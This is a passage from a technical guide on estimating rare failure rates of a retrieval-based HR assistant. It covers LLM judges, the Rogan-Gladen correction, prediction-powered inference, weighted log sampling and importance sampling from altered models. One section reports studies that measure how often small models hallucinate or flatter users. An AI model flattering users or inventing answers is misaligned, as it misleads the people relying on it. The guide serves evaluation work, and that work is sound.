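| 1 | 1 | Occasional errors in writing the answer | Vote over several drafts, or check each answer before sending it |

The failure rate should exclude the reruns. The team chose those ten questions because they had failed, so adding the 60 bad answers from the reruns to the original ten would raise the rate from 1% to 6.4%.

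## Grading with a language model when failures are rare

Rerunning and rewording ten failed questions gives the HR policy lead 200 more answers to grade, which takes nearly 17 hours. Measuring a 1% failure rate precisely would take hundreds of hours. An LLM judge can grade the answers much faster, but when the assistant fails in only 1% of them, even a fairly accurate judge can make several times as many mistakes as the assistant does.

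### Building and checking a judge

Each judge should check for one type of failure. Its prompt contains the rule, a few labelled examples, the employee's question, the assistant's answer and the text to compare the answer with. That text is the list of vital facts in the question's record for a judge of missing facts, and the policy documents for a judge of invented policies. The judge returns a pass or a fail with a short reason, which helps the policy lead see why it went wrong.

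A judge that decides only whether an answer is "good" has to weigh accuracy against tone, and engineers can't tell from its verdict what to fix. But false alarms from separate judges add up. Suppose the HR team uses one judge for each of its five types of bad answer. If each judge passes 99% of good answers and the judges make their mistakes independently, only about 95% of good answers will pass all five.

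The policy lead then labels 150 answers for one type of failure. To include enough bad ones, the team takes some from the diagnostic set and makes others by editing good answers. Suppose half of the 150 are bad. The team draws examples for the judge's prompt from 30 of the 150, tunes the prompt on another 60, and keeps the last 60 unseen until the prompt is final. Rewriting the prompt until the judge agrees with a set of labels partly fits it to the quirks of those labels, so only the unseen answers give a fair score.

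That score has two parts. Sensitivity is the share of bad answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. Suppose the judge flags 24 of the 30 bad answers in the final test and passes all 30 good ones. Its sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval from 61% to 92%. Its measured specificity is 100%, but with only 30 good answers, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate (the share of good answers flagged as bad) of up to 9.5%. The team can improve this estimate by labelling ordinary answers, nearly all of which are good. If the judge passes 300 good answers without a false alarm, its false-alarm rate is probably below 1%. Labelling 300 answers takes 15 hours at three minutes each.

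The team should report the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately. When only 1% of answers are bad, a judge that passed everything would be 99% accurate overall, while one with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would be only 94.9% accurate.

Pinterest uses language models to label posts that break its content rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company checks these models. Policy experts label a test set, and the company compares the model's results with the majority vote of three human reviewers before it starts using a new measurement. After that, people check a random part of each day's sample, and the company periodically tests the model on new expert labels. These later checks matter because a provider may update the model and the content changes.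 The HR team should likewise repeat its final test whenever it changes the judge's model or prompt.

### When most flags are false

Suppose the HR team's judge has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and grades a month of real use.

| | Bad answers | Good answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
| Judge passes | 200 | 94,050 | 94,250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

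The judge flags 5.75% of answers, almost six times the true failure rate, and only 14% of the flagged answers are actually bad. Good answers outnumber bad ones 99 to 1, so even a relatively low error rate on good answers produces many false flags.

The team might not notice this problem on its diagnostic set, where 10% of answers are bad and 64% of the same judge's flags would be correct. Even if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on two sets of answers, the share of its flags that are correct can differ greatly.

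The flagged share also barely changes when the system improves. If the engineers halve the failure rate to 0.5%, the flagged share falls only from 5.75% to about 5.4%. A slight increase in the judge's false-alarm rate could cancel out that drop.

Rarer failures need a judge with an even lower false-positive rate. Dobi and colleagues calculate what happens if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million items, 1,000 break the rule and the model wrongly flags 999 others. Even if it catches every real violation, about half of its detections are false. These rates are illustrative because Pinterest keeps its real ones confidential.

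Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to make false alarms as rare as possible while keeping sensitivity above a set level. It normally reports the model's uncorrected figure, and applies a correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. The HR judge's 5% false-alarm rate is far above that threshold, at 87% of its 5.75% measured rate. A measured rate of 1% could go uncorrected only if the false-alarm rate were below 0.1%, and showing that with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 good answers with no false alarms.

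### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the team knows how often the judge errs, it can estimate the failure rate from the share of answers the judge flags. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges.

Flags come from bad answers that the judge catches and good answers that it wrongly flags:

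share flagged = sensitivity × failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − failure rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the failure rate gives:

share flagged = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × failure rate + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the failure rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

failure rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the HR judge, this is (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0075 / 0.75 = 1%.

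The calculation works here because the example gives the judge's true error rates. A real team has only estimates of them, and a small error in the specificity can make the corrected failure rate badly wrong. The table shows the corrected rate for the same 5.75% flag rate under different assumptions about the judge.

| Assumed sensitivity | Specificity 94% | Specificity 95% | Specificity 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
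| 70% | −0.39% | 1.15% | 2.65% |
| 80% | −0.34% | 1.00% | 2.30% |
| 90% | −0.30% | 0.88% | 2.03% |

If the team assumes a specificity of 94% instead of 95%, it expects more false alarms than there are flags, so the corrected rate is negative. A ten-point error in the sensitivity changes the corrected rate much less.

At a 1% failure rate, a small error in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimated failure rate 99 times as much as an equal error in the sensitivity, because there are 99 good answers for every bad one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives the same ratio for a more elaborate correction.

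### Uncertainty from the labelled answers

The team estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which is a set of answers with both a human label and the judge's verdict. An honest interval for the failure rate has to include the uncertainty in those estimates. In the formula that Lee and colleagues use, adapted here to count bad answers, F is the failure rate, q the share flagged, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The judge grades n answers, and the calibration set has g good answers and b bad ones:

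variance = [ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − F)² × c(1 − c)/g + F² × s(1 − s)/b ] / (s + c − 1)²

The first term is the uncertainty from grading a limited number of answers, the second is from estimating the specificity, and the third is from estimating the sensitivity. For their actual interval, Lee and colleagues also adjust the counts slightly and cut off values below 0% or above 100%.

Suppose the judge grades 10,000 answers and the calibration set has 100 good answers and 100 bad ones. The standard error is 2.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval around the 1% estimate runs from zero to almost 7%. Nearly 99% of the variance comes from the second term, so running the judge on a million more answers would barely narrow the interval.

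Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten answers of each kind, then using the judge's mistakes on those to decide how to divide the remaining labels. In this example, most of the remaining labels should go to good answers. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of answers, people would have to label about 12,700 good ones to get a margin of plus or minus half a percentage point. The team could get the same margin without a judge by grading about 1,500 random answers by hand.

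Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than human grading alone with the same number of labels. By their condition, if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and the failure rate is 1%, both must be above 99%. They tested seven judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and none was good enough to beat human grading, whatever the rate being measured. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

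### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the judge's average error without estimating its sensitivity or specificity. Suppose the judge flags 5.75% of 10,000 answers. People grade a random sample of 1,000 from the full 10,000 and find that 1% are bad, while the judge flagged 5.8% of the same sample. The judge's rate is 4.8 percentage points too high on the sample, so subtracting 4.8 points from 5.75% gives an estimated bad-answer rate of 0.95%.

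This method can also be worse than ignoring the judge, because the judge's many false alarms add noise. A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human result and lets the judge adjust it:

estimate = human rate + weight × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample)

A weight of zero ignores the judge, and a weight of one gives ordinary prediction-powered inference. The best weight depends on how well the judge's flags predict bad answers. For the HR judge, 13.9% of flagged answers are bad, compared with 0.2% of passed ones. With plenty of judge verdicts, the best weight is the difference between these two rates, about 0.14. The estimate is then 0.99%, almost the same as the human result.

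*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for all three methods. The table applies them to a 1% failure rate and a judge with 80% sensitivity, assuming that people label a random sample and the judge grades an unlimited number of answers for free. It shows the number of human labels each method needs, divided by the number that human grading alone needs for the same precision.

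| Judge's specificity | Share of flags that are real | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered | Tuned (PPI++) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14% | 8.7 | 5.0 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 45% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.65 |
| 99.9% | 89% | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

When the judge has 95% specificity, the best of these methods saves only a tenth of the human labels. At 99.9%, all three save more than half. For rare failures, improving the judge's specificity therefore matters more than the choice of formula, although the tuned method does no harm when the judge is poor.

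These formulas assume large samples, so their intervals can be misleading when the human labels include only a few bad answers. The normal interval for a test with one failure has a similar problem.

### What the 2026 comparisons found

The simulations by Chen and colleagues match their formulas. The tuned method gave intervals 35 to 55% narrower than those from ordinary prediction-powered inference, and the Rogan-Gladen intervals were wider still. Two other methods, one of them based on maximum likelihood, did about as well as the tuned method. On real votes between pairs of chatbots, the 90% intervals from these three methods were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average, while the Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide.

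One advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction is that the calibration set can contain a different share of bad answers from real use. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased when the shares differ. The HR team's 150 labelled answers, half of which are bad, would therefore suit the Rogan-Gladen correction but not prediction-powered inference, which needs a random sample of the answers the team is measuring.

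That advantage depends on the judge making mistakes at the same rate on both sets, and it may not if the answers come from different systems. In Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, two judges graded answers to biology questions from two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but both judges were much worse at grading its answers than Qwen's. When both models shared one calibration set, the Rogan-Gladen correction for one judge put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen (95% interval 19 to 49). The tuned method, which used labels from each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points. If the HR team changes the assistant's language model, it should label some of the new answers before reusing its old estimates of the judge's error rates.

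Fiedler recommends checking sensitivity + specificity − 1 before trusting any correction. This score is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, and a low score is a sign that the corrected rate will be unstable. The HR judge scores 0.75, higher than either judge in Fiedler's maths and biology tests. But the score doesn't depend on how rare failures are, so a high score doesn't mean that the correction will work when the failure rate is 1%.

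Most of this evidence comes from much higher failure rates. Chen and colleagues simulated rates from 10% to 90%, and Lee and colleagues varied the rate in steps of five percentage points in their main simulation. Shen and colleagues tested a rate of 1%, but only with their own method. The method searches for the failure rate and judge error rates that best explain all the labels, while keeping the judge error rates within a range that the human labels support. On content-safety datasets, its average squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of the tuned method and similar ones.

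The method did badly when the true rate was 1%. Shen and colleagues simulated 1,000 tests with 10,000 judge verdicts and 25, 50 or 100 human labels. Even when the judge had 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the average estimate was 1.8% to 2.1%, about twice the true rate. With 100 human labels, the root-mean-square error was 7.7 percentage points, so some estimates must have been far off. This is probably because human-labelled samples this small often contain no bad answers, and the judge's sensitivity can't be estimated without them.

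The tuned method is the best supported of these corrections for a random sample of the assistant's own answers. But none of these comparisons shows that it gives reliable intervals at a 1% failure rate with a few hundred human labels.

### A gate that ignored the judge

No correction helps if the judge's verdicts are left out of the failure count. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports this problem in an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic gate decided whether each test conversation passed. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

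An LLM judge scored the conversations for how well the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule in the code, so the judge's scores did not affect the result. The judge noted suspected bugs in 125 of a set of 220 conversations, and the gate passed all 220.

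The judge also had no suitable category for many of the problems it flagged. Of its 125 notes, 114 described faults in confirming orders or keeping track of the cart, and it scored 113 of those under "brand voice". In one of these scenarios, a customer mentions a dairy allergy and then asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. An engineer looking for safety problems would be unlikely to search under "brand voice".

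The paper's title suggests that LLM judges miss four defects in five, but the result of zero out of 100 is weak evidence of how well a language model detects defects, because the gate ignored the model. The notes don't prove that the judge was accurate either, because it flagged possible bugs in 57% of conversations, and many of those may be false alarms. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one analyst reviewed the batch of 100, and that the conversations were generated tests with an unusually high share of difficult situations.

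The Rogan-Gladen correction could not have revealed the 23 defects, because when the grader flags no answers, the formula gives a failure rate of zero or less, however many answers are bad.

The HR team can catch a fault like this before launch by sending a few known bad answers through the whole testing system and checking that each one appears in the final count. The team should also be suspicious if a test of 100 answers produces no flags. A judge with 95% specificity has only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 good answers in a row, so something in the system is probably disconnected.

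### Screening with the judge and checking by hand

The judge can be useful even if most of its flags are false, as long as people check them. It grades every answer, and people then check every flag and a random sample of the passes. They use the judge's verdicts only to choose which answers to read, and they calculate the failure rate from their own verdicts.

Suppose the HR team does this for 10,000 randomly chosen answers.

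| Judge's verdict | Answers | Checked by people | Bad answers found | Estimated bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 575 | 575 | 80 | 80 |
| Pass | 9,425 | 1,000 | 2 | 19 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,575 | 82 | 99 |

The 80 bad answers among the flags are a complete count. People find two bad answers in a random 1,000 of the passes, or 0.2%, which implies about 19 missed failures in all 9,425 passes. The estimated total is 99, a failure rate of 0.99%. The team doesn't need to know the judge's sensitivity or specificity beforehand, and can now estimate the sensitivity as 80 out of 99, or 81%.

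The uncertainty is in the number of missed failures. For two bad answers in 1,000, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.02% to 0.72%, or between 2 and 68 missed failures. This puts the failure rate for these 10,000 answers between about 0.8% and 1.5%. A claim about future months needs a wider interval, because another 10,000 answers would contain a different number of failures by chance. If people had found no bad answers in the 1,000 passes, there could still be up to about 28 missed failures by the rule of three.

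Without a judge, people could have graded 1,575 random answers. They would have found about 16 bad ones, giving an interval from 0.6% to 1.6%. The judge helps more here than in the earlier table because people spend part of their time on the answers most likely to be bad. They also find 82 failures, rather than 16, for the engineers to study.

The estimate depends on people recognising bad answers, and they can miss some. When two annotators separately reviewed 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, they agreed 90% of the time on whether a conversation had a defect. But one found 15 defects and the other nine, and most disagreements were over real defects that one of them had missed. If an HR adviser overlooks one of the two bad answers among the passes, the estimate of missed failures falls from 19 to nine. A second adviser should therefore regrade some of the passes. The team should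 also mix flags and passes in one queue and hide the judge's verdicts, as Zhang and colleagues did for their annotators, so that the advisers read the passes as carefully as the flags.

Checking the 575 flags takes 48 hours, 41 of them spent on false alarms. A judge with 99% specificity would cut those 41 hours to about eight. But the team shouldn't reduce false alarms by letting the judge miss many more bad answers, because each bad answer found in the sample of passes stands for more than nine in the full set. With the same 1,575 human checks, a judge with 99.9% specificity but only 50% sensitivity would give a standard error of about 18 bad answers, compared with 14 for the original judge. Pinterest has good reason to prioritize reducing false alarms, because it usually reports its model's figure uncorrected. An HR team that checks every flag can tolerate more false alarms if the judge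 also catches more of the bad answers.

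## Estimating low failure rates with fewer trials

Having people check all of the judge's flags but only about a tenth of its passes is an example of a general method for measuring rare failures. A team samples more heavily from the cases most likely to fail, then weights each result to correct for the uneven sampling. A failure on a question sampled at five times the normal rate counts a fifth as much.

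### Two groups of questions

Suppose a simple program marks 10% of employees' questions as risky, perhaps because they mention two countries or a recently changed policy. The assistant fails on 8% of the risky questions and 0.22% of the others. The overall failure rate is 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 0.22%, or about 1%.

A random sample of 1,000 questions would contain about 100 risky ones and ten bad answers, and the standard error of the estimated rate would be 0.31 percentage points. In stratified sampling, the team decides how many questions to take from each group and combines the results using the groups' true shares:

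failure rate = 0.1 × (rate in the risky sample) + 0.9 × (rate in the other sample)

The estimate is most precise when the number of trials in each group is proportional to the group's share of all questions times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's failure rate. This product is 0.027 for the risky questions and 0.042 for the others, so the team should use 391 of its 1,000 trials on risky questions and 609 on the others. The standard error then falls to 0.22 percentage points. Without stratifying, a random sample would need about 2,060 trials to match that.

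| Risky questions | Other questions | Expected bad answers | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 10 | 0.31 |
| 391 | 609 | 33 | 0.22 |
| 500 | 500 | 41 | 0.22 |
| 900 | 100 | 72 | 0.43 |

An even split is almost as good as the best one, so the team needs only a rough idea of the two groups' failure rates. The 900-to-100 split finds the most bad answers but gives the worst estimate, because it takes only 100 questions from the larger group. A single failure among those 100 adds 0.9 percentage points to the estimated overall rate, and four tests in five will find none.

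The number of trials saved depends on how well the groups separate good answers from bad. For the routine and awkward questions from earlier, which fail 0.5% and 5.5% of the time, dividing trials between the two groups in the best way would save only a quarter of the trials.

Even with the best split, there is about a one-in-four chance that none of the 609 other questions will produce a failure. The usual formula then gives that group a standard error of zero, although by the rule of three it could contribute up to 0.44 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

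A tester who only wants to find bugs would run all 1,000 trials on risky questions and find about 80 bad answers. As with any diagnostic set, the results wouldn't give an overall failure rate. Weighting can't correct this if the tester follows up each failure with similar questions, because nobody then knows how likely each question was to be selected.

### Pinterest's sampling design

Pinterest uses a continuous risk score instead of two groups. As Dobi and colleagues describe, the company estimates each day what share of views went to posts that break a given rule. The models that help it enforce its rules already give each post a risk score, s. If C is the number of views the post received that day, its sampling weight is:

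weight = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

The exponents ν and γ control how strongly the sampling favours popular posts and risky posts, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant ε keeps every post's chance above zero. A post with no score can get the day's median score, so that new posts can still be sampled. Dividing a post's weight by the total of all weights gives p, the chance that a single draw picks that post.

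A language model then labels the sampled posts, with y = 1 for a violation and y = 0 otherwise. The estimate adds up over the sample:

share of views = Σ(C × y / p) / Σ(C / p)

Dividing by p, a post's chance of selection, corrects for the uneven sampling because a post that is twice as likely to be selected counts half as much. The risk score affects only which posts get labeled, so changing it shouldn't shift the estimate.

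Over a year of daily runs, samples that used the risk score contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone, depending on the policy area. Pinterest doesn't necessarily need 6 to 11 times fewer labels, because precision also depends on the weights. In a simulation with 300,000 artificial posts and 10,000 draws, raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by 46%. Getting an interval that narrow with γ at 0 would take about 3.4 times as many labels.

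Favouring risky posts too strongly makes the estimate less precise. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled posts were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. As with the 900-to-100 split, a few violations with low risk scores had such large weights that they dominated the estimate. Dobi and colleagues recommend piloting both γ = 0 and γ = 1, then using the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

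Pinterest monitors the weights with a formula for effective sample size, named after the statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (Σa)² / Σa², where a = C / p

This formula gives the number of draws when all the values of a are equal, and a smaller number when a few large values dominate. In the simulation, the result was 43% of the draws at γ = 1 and about 1% at γ = 4. A low result is a useful sign of extreme weights, but the formula is a poor measure of precision for rare failures. For example, it gives 100% at γ = 0, although the interval was much wider than at γ = 1.

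The formula also did not reflect a decline in the quality of the risk score. When Dobi and colleagues made the score worse at separating violations from other posts, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value and the interval widened by up to 63%, but the effective sample size barely changed. Pinterest's dashboards therefore also show the number of violations found. When the company updates its risk model, it runs the old and new scores side by side and checks that the two estimates agree.

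### Sampling the assistant's logs

The HR team can sample its logs in the same way. Each answer counts once, so the formulas don't need C. The risk score could use anything in the log, such as a weak match between the question and the top passage, passages from two countries, or a flag from the LLM judge. Three risk levels are enough to start with. In this hypothetical month, a program selects each answer at random with the stated probability, and people grade the selected answers.

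| Risk | Answers in the month | Chance of selection | Graded | Answers each one stands for | Bad answers found | Estimated bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5,000 | 10% | 500 | 10 | 60 | 600 |
| Medium | 15,000 | 2% | 300 | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Low | 80,000 | 0.5% | 400 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 1,200 | | 66 | 1,050 |

The estimated failure rate is 1.05%. Without the weights, the 66 bad answers among 1,200 would suggest 5.5%. The standard error is about 0.24 points, and a random sample would need about 1,800 graded answers to match it. (Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of only 595, which again understates the precision.)

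The one bad answer in the low-risk group accounts for 200 of the estimated 1,050. If the grader was wrong about it, the estimated rate falls to 0.85%. When Pinterest sees an unexpected jump, it relabels the same posts and sends the violations that most affect the estimate to policy experts. The HR team should have a second adviser regrade every low-risk failure and some low-risk passes.

A worse problem arises when the risk score fails to flag a whole type of failure. Suppose the assistant gives 100 bad answers a month about a new pension policy, all in the low-risk group. The sample has a 61% chance of containing none of them, which makes the estimate 100 too low. If it contains one, that answer counts as 200, and the estimate is 100 too high. The estimates are right on average over many months, but each month's estimate is wrong. Raising the low-risk selection chance to 2% would cut the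 chance of missing the whole type to 13%, but add 1,200 answers to grade.

The team should store each answer's selection chance with its grade, because it needs that chance to calculate the weights. The team can then use one sample for several estimates. Pinterest uses a single daily sample to estimate rates by country, content age and the part of the site where people saw the content. The HR team could add up the weights for German employees alone, although a small group may contain too few failures for a useful estimate.

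### Learning which questions fail

A team without a good risk score can try to learn one from failures. Kim and colleagues did this for their arithmetic templates with the cross-entropy method, which engineers developed for estimating the chances of rare events. An HR template might be "I'm in [country] on a [contract] and fell ill during [type of leave]. Do I get the days back?", with a list of possible values for each blank. The method works in rounds:

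1. Give every value of each blank the same chance.
2. Generate a batch of questions, run them and keep the ones that fail.
3. For each blank, work out how common each value is among the failures, counting a failure for less if the current chances made that question more likely.
4. Move each value's chance a tenth of the way towards that share, then generate a new batch.

After ten rounds, the method picks failure-prone values much more often. The researchers mix these learned chances with the original ones, so that every question remains possible, and estimate:

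failure rate = average of (f × P / Q)

Here f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, P is the question's original probability of being drawn, and Q is its probability under the mixture. If a tenth of the mixture comes from the original distribution, Q is at least a tenth of P, so no failure has a weight P/Q above 10.

The method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling to get an equally narrow interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where each run was a majority vote over 16 answers. On the same template, with the same mixture, the reduction was under threefold for votes over eight answers and almost zero for votes over four. Across the other models and templates, reductions ranged from zero to about 17-fold. Kim and colleagues found larger reductions when failures were rarer and more concentrated on a few inputs.

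These figures count each vote as one run, so the true number of model answers is up to 16 times higher for that model. Kim and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well without voting, and an ordinary HR assistant sends its first answer.

The HR team could use this method with any model and retriever, because it only has to send questions and grade the answers. The obstacle is grading, since the smallest version in the study used ten rounds of 500 questions, which would take the policy lead more than 400 hours to grade. A program could check the arithmetic answers, but HR answers need a person or an LLM judge. With an LLM judge, the method would probably also learn to find questions whose good answers the judge marks as bad.

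The team must also know how often employees ask each version of the question. The study gave every version the same chance, which here would give a version asked by one employee on an unusual contract as much weight as one asked by a thousand on the standard contract. The method also adjusts the chances for each blank separately. If shift workers get bad answers about sick leave and managers get them about parental leave, it will waste trials on managers asking about sick leave. Engineers can still see from the learned chances which values cause bad answers, and Kim and colleagues suggest using them to target fixes.

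### Sampling from an altered model

The methods so far choose which questions to test. Angell and colleagues keep the question fixed and estimate how often the model answers it badly. They collect answers from an altered copy of the model, which gives bad answers more often, and then weight each one:

failure probability = average of (h × p / q)

For each answer, h is 1 if the answer is bad and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities that the original model and the altered copy, respectively, would write that answer. A model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the original model would write a particular bad answer once in a million runs and the altered copy would write it once in a thousand, that answer counts as p/q, or a thousandth, of a failure. Statisticians call this importance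 sampling, and the weighting of Pinterest's posts and Kim's templates follows the same principle.

On harmful requests, 500 to 1,000 samples from the altered copy gave estimates similar to those from 10,000 ordinary samples, which is 10 to 20 times as many. The comparison is less certain for the rarest failures, because Angell and colleagues left out requests that produced no bad answer in the 10,000 ordinary samples.

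They also tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on questions that could lead a model to hallucinate or to flatter the user. They used 20 questions for each fault and had another language model judge the answers. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. It helped more with flattery, which was rarer than hallucination on these questions. The researchers chose leading questions because typical ones would almost never produce either fault, leaving nothing to check the estimates against. The results are only indirect evidence about rare hallucinations in everyday use. The test also involved no retrieval.

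The method also saves much less when estimating a product's overall failure rate than when estimating the failure rate on a single question. Like repeated runs, it can't remove the variation between questions, so with an intraclass correlation of 0.5 it could reduce the number of questions needed by at most half.

Building an altered copy usually requires examples of the failure, which are hard to collect when the failure is very rare. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them, because it trains the copy with a guiding score that can be calculated for any answer. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included.

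The researchers chose those events, each the appearance of a particular token in a short text, because they were simple enough for their true probabilities to be calculated accurately. The larger of the two models had 2.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. With 128 samples on the smaller model, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average. That is informative for a one-in-a-billion event, but for a 1% failure rate the same factor would give a range from 0.06% to 16%.

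Both methods can give very inaccurate estimates if the altered copy rarely produces one type of failure. Suppose the assistant invents a policy in 0.5% of its answers and applies the wrong country's rule in another 0.5%. The altered copy invents policies half the time but applies the wrong country's rule only once in 100,000 answers. In 99 out of 100 tests of 1,000 answers each, no wrong-country failure will appear, and the estimated failure rate will be about 0.5%. In the remaining test, a single wrong-country answer will have a weight of 500 and raise the estimate to about 50%. The estimates average to the correct 1% over all tests, but no single test gives an estimate close to 1%.

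A team would have trouble noticing this. Every bad answer in the 99 tests has the same small weight, so the effective sample size among the failures looks perfect. Yang and colleagues warn that this measure can stay high even when the copy misses whole regions of failure. They advise choosing a guiding score that covers every form of the failure, even if it also gives high marks to many good answers. Those answers only waste samples, but missing a form of failure can ruin the estimate.

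### Splitting a rare event into stages

A team can also break a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. If an event happens once in a million runs, it may be possible to define six stages, each reached by a tenth of the runs from the stage before. The team estimates the probability of reaching each stage from the previous one and multiplies the six estimates. At each stage, the team discards the runs that fell short, copies the ones that got through and varies the copies slightly, so that the next stage starts with a full set.

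In the ideal case of independent runs, 1,000 runs at each of the six stages (6,000 in total) would estimate the probability to within about 23% (one standard error). Ordinary sampling would need about 18.5 million runs for the same precision. The saving is far smaller for a 1% failure rate, where two stages of 500 runs each (1,000 in total), with a 10% chance at each stage, give the same precision as about 2,750 ordinary runs.

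A RAG system seems to have two natural stages, retrieval and answering. If the retriever misses the gold evidence for 5% of questions, and the assistant answers 20% of those badly, then missed evidence leads to bad answers on 1% of all questions. A program can check retrieval, so people only have to grade answers for the 5%. But the HR policy lead must first record the gold evidence for every question, which takes longer than grading an answer. The method also needs a separate estimate of how often the assistant answers badly when it has the right passage.

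### Extrapolating from inside the model

The methods described so far need to find at least some failures. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, also tried to estimate the chance of a failure without seeing one. A simple version of this approach records, on ordinary runs, how far a particular token was from being the model's top choice. It then fits a bell curve to these gaps and uses the curve to estimate the chance that the token becomes the top choice.

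The more elaborate version uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it chooses a token. It splits each run's activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of those that would produce the rare token.

Wu and Hilton tested these ideas on very small models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens, and the target probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produce the rare token, did better than extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

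Parulekar and Liu showed in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026) that this comparison depended on how the estimates were scored. For the rarest tokens, the importance-sampling methods often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. The original score was undefined at zero, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities. A team measuring an unknown failure rate can't make that adjustment. Parulekar and Liu introduced a score that handles zeros and lets the user decide how much more to penalize an underestimate than an overestimate.

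They also found that extrapolation tends to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest events. The two parts of the activations are uncorrelated but may still depend on each other, so some of the artificial combinations are unrealistic. Their method applies splitting to the activations, in stages that bring the target token progressively closer to the top. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting did better than extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted far more, extrapolation did better because it tended to overestimate.

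Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a safety guarantee. The activations their method finds may not correspond to any text a user could type, and they haven't tested the method on larger models.

### What a product team can use

The HR team probably uses a commercial model through its provider's interface, which limits its options.

| Method | Access needed | If retrieval varies between runs | If the method overlooks a type of failure |
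|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted sampling of logs | Logged questions and answers | Still works | Correct on average, but unreliable in any one month |
| Cross-entropy method | Many test runs and a cheap grader | Still works, but saves less if failures are irregular | Similar, as long as some questions come from the original distribution |
| Altered model | The model's weights and output probabilities | Covers one fixed set of passages | Usually far too low, occasionally far too high |
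| Splitting or extrapolation inside the model | The model's activations | Untested | Can't reveal it, because each estimate covers one chosen output |

Some providers report the probabilities of the tokens their model generates, but importance sampling needs the original model's probability for answers the altered copy wrote. So a team would normally need an open model that it can run and modify.

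Retrieval adds a further difficulty, because if the passages in the prompt are fixed, an altered model can reveal only failures in writing the answer. Most of the errors that Leung and colleagues studied began earlier. In principle, the method could include searches that the model plans itself, because the search engine responds to a given query in the same way for both copies of the model and its contribution cancels out of the weight. But small differences between the two copies multiply over a long series of steps, and Yang and colleagues warn that this can make the weights extremely uneven.

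Nazeri and colleagues use a program that searches for bad answers to one question and adds up the model's probabilities of writing them. If the grader is right, the total is a guaranteed lower bound on the true failure probability. In one experiment on a small model, the bound was about four in ten million, while ordinary sampling with the same budget found no failures and gave an upper limit of 5.2%. The lower bound shows that a failure is possible, but a team can't use it to approve a release because the true probability could be higher.

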